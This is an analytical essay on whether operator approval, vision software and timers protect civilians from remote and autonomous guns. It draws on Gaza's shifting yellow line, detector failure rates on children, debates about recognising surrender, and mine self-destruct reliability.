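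A human operator could prevent some of these deaths if his orders let him use his judgment. In the invented village, a soldier at a screen could have noticed the returning families, the ceasefire or the raised hands, and withheld his approval. But requiring his approval guarantees only that a person makes the decision to fire. If his orders are to fire on whoever crosses a line, he applies the same rule as a machine would, and he will probably kill many of the same people.

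Gaza since the October 2025 ceasefire is the largest recent case for testing whether a human operator prevents these deaths, though an imperfect one. People fire the weapons there, some of them by remote control, and most of the available evidence concerns soldiers' orders rather than their equipment.

### A boundary that moved

The ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ran Gaza, took effect on 10 October 2025. Israeli troops withdrew to what became known as the yellow line, which left them in control of about half of Gaza. More than two million Palestinians live on the other side, mostly near the coast.

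Nobody ever defined the line precisely, according to the Associated Press' *Israel is building a miles-long earthen barrier inside Gaza, entrenching its division*. The Israeli army and the White House published different maps. Troops marked some stretches with yellow blocks and barrels and left others unmarked. In January 2026 the analyst Chris Osiek, who works out locations from videos, told the Associated Press that in at least four urban areas the blocks stood several hundred metres further into Gaza than on the army's map. An Israeli military official said any deviation was a few metres. The director of a Gaza City hospital said he nearly walked across the line on a visit to Khan Younis before local people shouted at him to turn back.

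The army said in May 2026 that it had clearly marked the whole line, but in July it said it was still marking it. By then the line had moved. In *Israel's yellow line, a shifting edge of war pushing Gazans from home* (al-Mughrabi and Hajjaj, 2026), residents of at least five areas said troops had pushed the blocks forward within the previous ten days, into districts where people were living. Some residents received warnings by text message or from loudspeakers on drones.

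In March the army had also added an "orange zone", which it showed on maps for aid groups but did not mark on the ground. NPR's *9 months into a ceasefire, Israel now controls nearly 70% of Gaza* (2026) describes families still living inside it, in the ruins of al-Shujaiya. Like the woman who picked fruit in the orchard, they could be in a guarded area without going anywhere new.

### Who died near the line

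The United Nations verified that 196 Palestinians, including 18 women and 43 children, were killed between 10 October 2025 and early April 2026 in Israeli attacks reported near areas where Israeli forces were deployed. The Humanitarian Country Team's *Expansion of areas under Israeli control in Gaza endangers civilians*, a joint statement by UN agencies and aid organisations, adds that many of the dead were reportedly moving through places without clear markings.

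The figure is good evidence that people were dying near the troops, and that nearly a third of them were women or children. But the statement doesn't break the total down by weapon or give the number of fighters among the 135 men, so it doesn't show how many of the dead were bystanders or how many, if any, were killed by remotely operated guns.

By mid-January, Gaza's Health Ministry had attributed 77 deaths to gunfire near the line, including 62 people who had crossed it. The army acknowledged killing 57 people there and said most were militants. The totals are fairly close, so the dispute is mainly about who the dead were.

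Some individual cases are better documented than the totals. Soldiers shot Zaher Shamia, 17, on 10 December while he was playing with friends near the line in Jabaliya. Two doctors confirmed the gunshot wounds, and an Israeli official told the Associated Press that he knew the boy was a civilian. The family of Ahed al-Bayouk, a three-year-old girl, says gunfire killed her outside their tent near the line on 7 December. The army denies killing her.

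The army says its soldiers shout a warning and then fire warning shots when someone crosses the line, but may act at once against an immediate threat. An official acknowledged that some civilians had died but said many turn back at the warning shots. Another officer said Hamas sends fighters and civilians towards the line to see how the troops will react.

The soldiers do face danger. Militants killed five of them between the start of the ceasefire and July 2026, and Israel National News' *Ceasefire violation* (2026) reported on 1 December that someone had again fired at troops near the line, injuring no one. The army's reports of its own shootings are harder to check. In Israel National News' *IDF* (2026), a brief item from October, the army is the source for the claims that a man who crossed was a terrorist and that he posed an immediate threat.

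### Guns on cranes

The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights' *Ongoing Genocide in Gaza* (June 2026) reports that the army had put machine guns and cameras on cranes at 23 places behind the line. From that height the guns can reach residential areas as far away as the coast. The centre's field researchers say soldiers operate some of the guns remotely, which implies that others have a gunner on site.

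Three days later, on 19 June, a spokesman for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said a bullet from a crane-mounted gun had hit a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent. UNICEF's *Geneva Palais Briefing* (2026) lists her among the injured. This account supports the claim that such guns exist and have hit a child, but it doesn't establish whether the gunner was on the crane or in a control room, or what he was aiming at. The number of sites comes only from the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights. The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* (2026) repeats that number and adds a local journalist's claim that the cranes killed three people in one week, but includes no reply from the army.

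The centre's examples show how hard it is to trace a shot to its source. A shot from an unidentified source killed Khalil al-Masri, 43, as he sat with friends at a café in Gaza City. The centre heard that the fire had come from an area with both cranes and ordinary army positions. A better-documented case, on 14 June, involved no remote control. Soldiers in a house called out to two men and a three-year-old boy about 60 metres outside the yellow blocks. One man raised his hands and sat down. The boy's father ran, carrying him, and the soldiers fired, wounding the father and killing the child.

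Armed quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, are another kind of remotely operated gun. Mimi Syed (2026), a doctor who worked in Gaza in August and September 2024, documented 18 children with gunshot wounds, some of them fatal. Witnesses attributed about nine in ten cases to quadcopters. The group is small and predates the ceasefire, and people under fire may mistake where a shot came from. But if the witnesses were right, an operator with a camera didn't prevent those shootings either.

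A stray bullet would explain some of these cases even if the target was correctly identified. An operator can approve a shot at a man near the line without seeing the tent a kilometre behind him. The Phalanx rounds that hit USS Iwo Jima also did damage beyond the intended target, and human approval of the target would not by itself have prevented it.

### What the soldiers were told

Three Israeli reservists who served in Gaza between October and January described their orders in the Associated Press' *'To call it a ceasefire is a joke'* (2026). "If someone crosses the line, you shoot them," one recalled. Breaking the Silence, which had collected the earlier testimony from Gaza's buffer zone, heard from a soldier who was told to "eliminate him no matter what". One reservist said that his superiors considered marking the line "too much work" and thought Palestinians should know where it was.

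Officers gave a similar account to Green Shaulov (2026) in *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*. One said his battalion commander had told them that any adult who crossed was subject to "shoot to kill". The officers also said that the order had recently changed, and that the commander of the Gaza Division had visited outposts and told troops to follow the procedure for arresting a suspect, which ends at most with shots at the legs. He reportedly said the change followed criticism of several incidents, including the shooting of a Palestinian who used crutches and the killing of two aid-truck drivers.

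The army denies that its rules changed and says the visits were meant to clarify procedures after incidents it saw as problematic. It also says it doesn't target civilians merely for approaching the line. The soldiers are all anonymous and can't speak for every unit. But some of the officers who described the old order wanted it back. One reservist, who called the arrest procedure "the start of a slippery slope", had no obvious reason to invent a harsh order to discredit the army. The soldiers' accounts make it likely that at least some units had orders to shoot any adult who crossed.

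That order is slightly better than a mine's rule, because it spares children. But to apply it, a soldier has to judge a stranger's age, perhaps from several hundred metres away. It also gives him no reason to ask whether an adult is lost, fetching firewood or on crutches. The officers applying the order acknowledged that Palestinians approach or cross the line every day and that not all of them are terrorists.

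People have reason to come near the line where the blocks marking it stand beside their homes. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights describes people being shot as they tried to reach houses only metres from the markers. An officer at one post told reporters that there was "no reason for anyone to come near the line", which may be true of the empty ground in front of his position.

If the order did change, Gaza offers something close to an experiment, because the same troops held the same line with the same weapons under a different instruction. One officer complained afterwards that large numbers of people were crossing and nobody was approving fire. He saw this as a failure, but it is also what operator approval is supposed to achieve. Soldiers who had been shooting people were now letting them go, although their cameras had not improved.

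Confirming this would take figures. ACLED, the project that logs violent events, recorded 58 deaths near or across the line in January and 73 in April, before the reported change. Measuring the effect would require the same count for the following months and the number of people who crossed, because deaths could also fall if people became too frightened to go near the line. The shootings didn't stop entirely, as the October killing shows.

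The officers who opposed the change saw signs that Hamas was reorganising, and they feared that it would take restraint as weakness and send more people to probe their positions. A soldier who waits to be sure may let an armed man get within range. These are serious reasons to accept more civilian deaths in exchange for security, but they do not show that a human operator prevents those deaths.

### The girl with the goats

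Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now studies military technology, was once in much the same position as the troops at the yellow line. In 2004 (Burt, *Book review*, 2018), he was with a sniper team on a mountaintop near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan, watching for Taliban fighters. The team had little cover, and people in the nearby village knew it was there.

In his Carnegie Council talk *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how a girl of five or six with a couple of goats walked a long loop around a team of soldiers and kept looking at them. The soldiers heard the chirp of a radio and later realised that she had been reporting their position. She left, and Taliban fighters arrived soon after. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to withdraw.

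Afterwards the soldiers discussed what they would do if it happened again. They thought they might catch a civilian who came near and search the person for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre believes the laws of war would have allowed it, because she was scouting for the enemy and the law sets no minimum age for taking part in fighting. He also believes it would have been wrong, and says a machine programmed to comply with the law "would have killed this little girl".

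His conclusion about the machine goes a little too far. Even if he is right about the law, it would have allowed the soldiers to shoot her but not required them to, so a machine could obey the law and still not shoot. A machine would kill her if it were told to shoot everyone it lawfully may, but a soldier given that instruction would also be under orders to shoot her.

The Rangers had no order to fire on whoever came up the mountain. They could see that she was a small child, they had time to watch her, and they were free to decide that her radio didn't justify shooting her. She probably helped the fighters find them, which makes the example more useful than one in which the child turns out to be harmless. It shows people accepting a military risk to avoid killing her.

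Scharre's story is a single case, told to make a point, and other soldiers might have fired. But it suggests that an army that wanted its operators to avoid the mistakes of a fixed rule would have to start by giving them permission to let someone go. Officers near Kafr Qasim spared returning villagers without that permission, but an army can't count on soldiers to disobey orders.

The Rangers' plan for next time also depended on being there, where they could walk over and search a suspect. Without a patrol nearby, the operator of a remote gun can't do that, so he has to choose between warning, shooting and doing nothing.

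### Do people believe the machine too readily?

An operator who is free to refuse may still approve a bad shot because the system has labelled someone a threat. Researchers call this tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes crew as an example of algorithm aversion.

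One of the few experiments with a military sample gave a target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet made an identification alone, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task.

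This result is mildly encouraging. West Point teaches its cadets about artificial intelligence and about decisions in combat, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. It couldn't reproduce the fatigue of a long night shift or the fear of letting through a man with a bomb.

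Studies outside the military also suggest that automation bias depends on the setting. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give people reasons along with their advice. It includes nine findings of automation bias and four of none. Five of the nine came from online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real jobs. An operator has a great deal at stake, which should help, but his job may consist mostly of dismissing false alarms, and boredom could make him more like the online workers.

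Accuracy can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who learned to trust the gun on the hill because it was accurate in its first weeks would therefore be less ready to doubt it when the villagers came back.

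The invented figures for that gun show how much depends on the operator's doubt. For every 100 people who enter after the villagers' return, its sensor picks out about 1 hostile person and 5 civilians. Suppose the operator checks each person the sensor picks out and always approves fire on the hostile one.

| Civilians picked out by the sensor whom the operator wrongly approves | Civilians shot per 1,000 who enter | Civilian share of those shot |
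|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 84% |
| Half | 25 | 72% |
| One in ten | 5 | 34% |
| One in a hundred | 0.5 | 5% |

An operator who catches half of the sensor's mistakes saves half of the civilians the weapon would otherwise have shot. But most of the people he shoots will still be civilians unless he catches more than four in five of the mistakes.

Automation bias and strict orders can be hard for an outsider to tell apart, since in both cases a person approves whatever the system proposes. Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to generate possible targets in Gaza. Early reports described operators with only seconds to check each name. The researchers think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. If so, training operators to be more sceptical would have done little, because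 their commanders had decided how much error to tolerate.

### Distance, time and too many guns

The soldiers in Gaza said they often couldn't tell whom they were shooting at. One reservist, posted several hundred metres from the line, said that troops had to give coordinates and get a superior's approval before a strike. But people kept moving, and soldiers sometimes gave coordinates based on a hunch or on where they had last seen someone. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 170 metres in two minutes. The superior may know only the coordinates, in which case he can't check who is there before approving the strike.

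A camera helps only if it shows enough detail. Suppose a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 200 metres of ground. A person half a metre across takes up about five pixels, and a rifle barrel or a walking stick is less than one pixel thick. If the operator zooms in until the picture covers 10 metres, the person is nearly 100 pixels wide, but the rest of the ground is out of view. To study one person while still watching the whole area, the operator needs a second camera or a second soldier.

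Time pressure at a fence differs from that on a ship. At the section of the yellow line that the army showed to journalists, the nearest Israeli post was about 500 metres back. Someone on foot would need about six minutes to reach it, which leaves time to call out, look again and ask a colleague. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would take 36 seconds, and a man with a rifle could shoot from where he was, so soldiers sometimes have to decide quickly. But a rule that requires the same haste for everyone who crosses deprives operators of minutes they could have used to find out who the person was.

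An operator who controls too many guns also loses those minutes. Remote control appeals to armies partly because it lets fewer soldiers cover more ground, but this leaves each soldier with a larger share of the decisions. Software has already let fewer people do the same amount of other military work. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the American targeting system Maven matched the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

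Suppose each gun raises two alarms an hour at random times, and the operator needs two minutes to judge each one properly. With one gun, he is busy for 4 minutes an hour, and there is a 7 per cent chance that he is still dealing with one alarm when the next arrives. With ten guns, he is busy for 40 minutes an hour, and the chance rises to 67 per cent. With twenty guns, he has 80 minutes of work an hour. He can keep up only by cutting each decision to 90 seconds or less and never taking a break, and the easiest way to save time is to accept what the system proposes.

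The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights doesn't report how many of the crane guns each soldier controls. Assigning two people to each gun, as with the SGR-A1, is far safer but saves little manpower. An army could also queue the alarms and keep each gun from firing until the operator reaches its alarm. Some intruders would then get through while the operator was busy, and armies buy sentry guns largely to prevent that.

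## Can a weapon's sensors tell a child or a bystander from an intruder?

An operator overseeing twenty guns would have far less to do if software screened out harmless people and alerted him only to likely attackers. The software would have to detect a person and recognise visible details such as size, a rifle or raised hands. It would then have to judge the person's status or intentions, which determine whether anyone may shoot that person.

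The girl with the goats, whom the Rangers watched in Afghanistan, shows how different these tasks are. A good camera would have found her easily, and good software might have correctly labelled her an unarmed child, but neither would have revealed that she was reporting the soldiers' position. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, a theft that would look the same on camera whatever his motive. If he does it for personal gain, he remains protected from attack, but if he does it to help the enemy, he loses that protection during the theft.

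A high score for finding people is therefore little evidence that a weapon can tell intruders from bystanders. The invented gun on the hill found everyone who came up the road, and after the villagers returned, it fired mostly on them.

Designers sometimes use a visible feature to decide whether someone is a civilian. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes software for remotely operated robots that classifies anyone without a gun as a civilian. It draws a red box around anyone with a gun and displays a percentage as the probability that he is a terrorist. At best, this is the probability that he has a gun, so an armed policeman would score high and a man with a hidden bomb would score close to zero. Article 36 argued in 2019 that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make someone a valid target, even together with his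 clothing, gestures, height and location.

### Tests from the road

Most public tests of person detection come from research on self-driving cars. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that detectors did clearly worse on children. For *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues then ran eight detectors on street pictures from four driving datasets, in which they had labelled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children. The table gives the average share of each group that the detectors missed.

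| Conditions | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| Rain | 29.1% | 50.6% |

Detectors varied widely around the averages. One of the best, Faster R-CNN, missed 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children, while the worst, PRNet, missed 45 per cent of adults and 61 per cent of children. Detectors that found more adults mostly found more children too, but even the best ones missed about a quarter of the children. Li and colleagues think detectors probably miss children more often because smaller bodies fill fewer pixels.

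Only 591 of the pedestrians were children. The percentages imply that about 71 of them appeared in night pictures and about 20 in rain, so those two figures are rough. There were too few pictures of fog or snow to test either.

For a car, missing a child is the dangerous error. A gun that fires on everyone it detects would not fire at a child it missed, so these results do not show that such guns are especially dangerous to children. But if a gun is supposed to hold its fire when a child is near the target, missing the child is dangerous, because the gun could detect a father, miss the daughter beside him, and fire.

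Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, used a much larger set of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and included versions of a newer detector, YOLOv12. They did not test children separately. The detectors more often missed people who stood with their legs together, kept their arms straight or were side-on to the camera. Hiding the lower body caused more misses than hiding the head or upper body, which suggests that detectors would miss more people in long grass or behind a low wall.

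### Heat, snow and unfamiliar pictures

Sentry guns rely heavily on thermal images, and detectors that use these images can fail badly when image quality drops. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tested object detection in infrared images with simulated weather and camera faults. One version of its detector scored about 82 on clean images, 38 in simulated frost and 14 in simulated snow. Real snow may be easier or harder for a detector. Li and colleagues avoided simulated weather in their own tests because it may not match real conditions.

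Unfamiliar images can reduce a detector's performance as much as snow does. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) trained the same detector on several sets of thermal images and tested each version on all of them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and are higher when a detector finds more targets and raises fewer false alarms. On three of the sets, detectors scored between 0.685 and 0.747 when tested on the kind of images they were trained on. Detectors trained on greyscale images scored below 0.095 on a fourth set, which showed heat in artificial colours. A detector trained on that fourth set did considerably better on the others.

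The targets in that study were drones, not people, and the sets also differed in scenery and camera position, so the colours may not explain the whole drop. The study also found that when a camera automatically adjusted its contrast, the detector could suddenly lose a target and fail to find it again. The camera on a gun that guards a road is exposed to such changes every day, between a cold dawn and a hot noon.

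Detecting people from a fixed gun is easier in some ways than from a car, and harder in others. The background stays the same all day, which makes movement easier to spot, and the gun can combine a camera with radar. But the people are usually further away, and some of them are trying to hide. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. In the control-room picture described earlier, which spread 1,920 pixels over 200 metres, an adult would be about 17 pixels tall and a small child about 11. The camera would have to zoom in to a width of roughly 40 metres for that child to reach the road test's minimum size.

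Armies and manufacturers seldom publish their own test data, so outsiders can't tell whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. The road tests give good reason to ask how well a gun's sensors detect people at night, in snow and when they are children, but they can't show how well any particular gun does.

### Recognising a child

Software that detects a child may label the child only as a "person". *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project to give slow walkers more time at traffic lights, examined three well-known pedestrian datasets and found no labels for children, elderly people or wheelchair users. Its researchers knew of only one public dataset that had all three. *PMMA* (2026) found that driving datasets put people with walkers or canes in the same category as other pedestrians. A detector trained on such data could detect the man on crutches who was shot near the yellow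 line in Gaza, but it would have no category to distinguish him from other people on foot.

Commercial software can estimate age, mostly from faces. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) tested ready-made tools on ordinary pictures, many of which don't show a clear face. The best method recognised 75.3 per cent of the pictures that contained a child. A guard weapon would often have a harder task, since its sensors may detect only a person's heat outline from behind.

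Teenagers such as Zaher Shamia, a 17-year-old whom soldiers shot near the yellow line, are even harder to tell from adults. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) reports that systems trained mainly on adults judge children's ages poorly, and that accuracy falls sharply for adolescents. Researchers in that field measure how often a system mistakes someone under 16 or 18 for an adult, because an average error in years can hide those mistakes. The same measure would suit a weapon meant to spare children.

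Models that interpret images and text together now beat people at some visual tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 caught every AI-made portrait, but it also called 22.7 per cent of the real photographs AI-made. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, called about two-thirds of the real photographs AI-made. Llama 4 Maverick accepted nearly all the real photographs but caught only 9 per cent of the portraits made by one image generator. The models differed widely in how much evidence they needed before they called a picture fake. Spotting fake portraits is very different from guarding a road, but anyone who put such a model in a weapon would also have to choose how much evidence it needs before it treats someone as an intruder, and errors in either direction could kill people.

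Researchers also use these models to read a limited kind of intention. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) concerns whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road. The camera shows within seconds whether he did, so researchers can easily collect examples with known answers. It is much harder to train a model to recognize hostility this way. A man who walks up to a fence and goes home again may have been looking for a goat or counting the guards, and the film doesn't show which.

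### Raised hands

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) asked what happens when a soldier surrenders. He was willing to assume that machines would learn to tell soldiers from civilians in at least some places, and suggested that software might look for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm.

The machine would first have to notice that a surrendering soldier had dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up, which Sparrow thinks is much harder than finding him. It would then have to understand what he meant, because signs of surrender vary between countries and between types of unit. According to Sparrow, a surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands. He also intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that ignoring it would be unreasonable.

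Fake surrenders make the problem worse. If a gun is programmed not to shoot anyone with raised hands, attackers can raise theirs whenever it aims at them. If its software tries to detect fake surrenders, the gun may shoot people who are really giving up.

Part of Sparrow's argument is out of date. He wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects from a moving machine in natural light, but software has improved a great deal since. The SGR-A1 could reportedly detect raised hands and a dropped weapon years before his article appeared. His point about context has held up better, because a clearer image of a gesture isn't enough to determine what the person means by it.

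*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that a weapon can recognise surrender without working out what a soldier is thinking. The law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and he is responsible for making that intention clear. The usual signs, such as laying down arms and raising hands, also leave him unable to do harm. The article maintains that machines can reliably recognise these signs and that some existing systems already do.

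This is a good reply to anyone who demands that a machine know what a soldier is thinking, but it works less well when his movements are unclear. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people partly because of cases like that of a soldier who may be either laying down his rifle or preparing to shoulder it. The difference may be obvious a second or two later, but by then he may have fired. Better sensors would shorten the wait but not eliminate it.

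*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes recognising protected people as ranging from easy to difficult, "but not impossible", and shows software picking out red crosses on the tents and trucks of a military hospital. The software used Faster R-CNN, the type of detector that missed a quarter of the children in the road tests, but a red cross is a standard sign painted to be seen. As *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out, most protected people carry no emblem, so a weapon would have to recognise from images that they are surrendering, wounded or unarmed.

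*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law requires less of a pilot, who can't hear a wounded man scream, than of a soldier in the trench with the wounded man. That seems right for a pilot passing at speed. But a man lying still may be in view of a gun fixed beside a road for many minutes, so the gun's users can't as easily plead lack of time. The article also accepts that attackers who can't recognise incapacitated people must limit their weapons to striking enemies who are clearly not incapacitated.

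Even if a weapon recognises a surrender perfectly, someone has to take the prisoner, and Sparrow notes that a machine probably can't. Suppose a man raises his hands in front of a gun when no patrol is near. He can't keep them up indefinitely, and the law protects him only while he doesn't try to escape, so it is unclear whether he may walk home. The photographed test of the SGR-A1 presumably avoided this problem because someone was there to tell the man playing the enemy when he could lower his hands.

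### The case for a machine that can wait

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the strongest case on the other side in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He starts from the behaviour of human soldiers, who have killed civilians throughout history out of fear, revenge, frustration and obedience to unclear orders, despite laws and training. In a later debate, Arkin called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable".

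Arkin argues that a machine has no fear or anger and doesn't need to protect itself. When it is unsure who someone is, it can hold its fire even at the risk of being destroyed, which is a lot to ask of a young soldier. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It doesn't have to make new evidence fit what it already expects, as the crew of USS Vincennes seems to have done. It could also record what the soldiers around it do and report crimes. If such machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, more civilians would die if armies refused to use them, and Arkin thinks there might even be a moral duty to use them.

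His laboratory had built only a prototype, which it tested in simulation. He lists recognising people who are out of the fight among the unsolved problems. He expects success in narrow situations where machines work alongside soldiers, but "not soon and not easily". He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. Article 36 dismisses his proposed software as an "imaginary" fix. The software was unfinished, but that doesn't refute his comparison with soldiers as they actually behave.

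Sparrow describes three standards a machine might have to meet: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, or near perfection. Arkin uses the lowest. That is sensible if the aim is to reduce deaths, since a machine that does better than real soldiers saves lives even if it falls short of ideal soldiers. But the result depends on which soldiers the machine is compared with. The officers who spared villagers near Kafr Qasim would be much harder to beat than troops with orders to shoot anyone who crosses a line.

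Arkin's point about self-protection is persuasive for a robot that enters a house ahead of soldiers, because if it waits too long to fire, the army loses only a robot. But a guard weapon protects other people, such as soldiers asleep in a post behind it. When it holds its fire, they bear the risk, and they have as much reason to be afraid as any sentry.

A detector gives each person it finds a confidence score, and its users choose the lowest score that counts. The road tests give some idea of how many more people it misses when that threshold is raised. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.75, the share of people missed by the best detector rose from 1.2 to 10.8 per cent, and the share missed by another, ALFNet, rose from 7.2 to 60.6 per cent. A gun's video camera takes many images of the same person, so it would probably miss fewer people than these tests on single pictures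 suggest.

The invented gun on the hill can illustrate the loss of life. Suppose its sensor gives everyone a hostility score, and the scores of attackers and civilians form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. At the original setting, the gun fires on 95 per cent of attackers and 5 per cent of civilians. The table shows what happens at stricter settings when 1,000 people come up the road, 10 of them hostile.

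| Share of civilians the gun fires on | Civilians fired on, out of 990 | Attackers who get past, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4.2 |

The strictest setting spares 49 civilians and lets nearly four more attackers through. Many people would accept that exchange, but the soldiers in the post might not, especially if one attacker could kill all of them. An army could make the strict setting safer for them by adding human guards or stronger walls, but that would use some of the manpower the gun was meant to save. Arkin is right that a machine can be more patient than a soldier, but how patient it is depends on the setting its commander chooses.

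Holding fire when the software is uncertain also protects a bystander only if the software can measure its uncertainty about whether she is an intruder, not just whether she is a person. In clear weather, a detector can identify a villager walking up the road as a person with high confidence. If the firing rule treats every person as hostile, the gun will then fire on her.

Sparrow discusses a stricter version of Arkin's idea, which would let machines attack only forces that are firing their weapons, since these have clearly not surrendered. This rule would protect nearly every child and villager, and the machine would have to detect firing rather than judge intention. But it lets the attacker shoot first, and the gun would do nothing about a scout or a man quietly laying a bomb. Sparrow expects armies to find the rule too restrictive.

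### Who can answer a challenge?

A weapon that can't identify a person can still demand that he surrender. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposes a rule under which the weapon would keep tracking anyone who complies but would not attack him. The rule protects only people who hear the demand, understand it and obey in time.

A deaf man may not know that anyone has spoken, and a shell exploding nearby can temporarily deafen anyone. A migrant worker may hear the words but not understand them. A three-year-old may understand them and still run to her mother or hide. Someone with a walking frame can't easily raise both hands. Requiring a secret code is worse than ordering people to stop, because even a healthy adult who understands every word won't know the code unless someone has taught it to him.

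Small failures at each stage of a challenge add up. If 95 per cent of harmless people hear it, 90 per cent of those understand it, and 90 per cent of those obey in time, only 77 per cent pass. The other 23 per cent look like intruders who have ignored a warning. Flashing lights would help some deaf people, and recordings in several languages would help some foreigners, but neither would help a toddler much.

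A challenge is still much better than silence, because many people do turn back and an operator can learn something from how a person reacts. The danger is in treating a failure to respond as proof of hostility. Article 36 warns that people inside a weapon's danger zone may have to show that they are not targets, although the law presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. An army could program the gun to hold its fire when nobody answers, but then an attacker could avoid being shot just by keeping quiet.

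Human guards can misuse a challenge in the same way. On 14 June, Israeli soldiers killed a three-year-old near the yellow line. He was too young to answer their call, so his life depended on how his father reacted.

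## Can timers, fences and off-switches keep people safe when circumstances change?

An army that can't trust a weapon to recognise a child can still use timers and off-switches to limit when the weapon is live, and fences to limit who can get near it. None of these needs to identify anyone. In the invented village, a timer would shut down a gun left running after the fighting, a fence would keep out families who might wander in, and an off-switch would let soldiers turn the gun off for the ceasefire at noon. All three would probably be too slow to protect the scout who raises his hands at the first shot.

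### Mines that destroy themselves

The main international standard for timers is in the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It came into force in December 1998, and the United Nations lists 107 parties. The protocol distinguishes self-destruction, which blows the mine up after a set time, from self-deactivation, which leaves it unable to work because a part it needs, such as the battery, has run out for good. A deactivated mine still lies in the field with its explosive inside.

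Anti-personnel mines must have both mechanisms if aircraft or artillery scatter them, or if soldiers lay them by hand outside a marked and guarded area. Manufacturers must design them so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to 10 may still work after 120. The standard doesn't limit how many of the 1,000 work between those dates, so all of them could stay live for most of that time.

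These percentages cover only mines that arm after landing, and some mines never arm. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO) on mines in the 1991 Gulf War, describes tests of the Gator, an American system that scatters mines from aircraft. About 5 per cent of its anti-personnel mines failed to arm. At that rate, a drop of 10,000 would leave about 500 unexploded mines that the protocol's figures don't include.

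The rule for anti-vehicle mines is looser. Those scattered by aircraft or artillery need a timer only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no limit on how often the timers may fail.

### Twelve duds or two thousand?

American forces in the Gulf War could set their scatterable mines to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99 per cent, and testers reported that none of the almost 67,000 mines they tried over 14 years was left live. In 2020 officials put the chance that an anti-personnel mine would still be active after its set time at 6 in 1 million (The Washington Times, 2020).

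The armed services reported using about 118,000 of these mines in the war. At the Pentagon's rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, and the company reported finding 1,977 there. That is 1.7 per cent of all the mines used, and the count excludes the other six sectors and Iraq.

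The company's count includes 746 duds of an artillery-fired anti-tank type, but the services reported firing only 432 mines of that type. Either the troops fired more than they recorded or the company misidentified some of what it found. The Department of Defense complained of factual inaccuracies in a draft of the GAO's report, but it supplied no alternative figures and had used the same company's data in its own study of clearance costs. A Pentagon official who managed mine programmes had also visited the site and judged the company's methods thorough and accurate.

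Leaving out the artillery mines avoids the problem and changes the result little. The company found 1,046 Gator duds, and the services had dropped about 117,000 Gator mines. Even if there were no other duds, the failure rate was about 90 times the official one. For the anti-personnel Gators alone, it was 3 per cent. A 1998 Army manual quoted by the GAO gave an estimate much closer to these rates than the Pentagon's briefings did, with 2 to 5 per cent of American scatterable mines expected to fail to self-destruct as intended.

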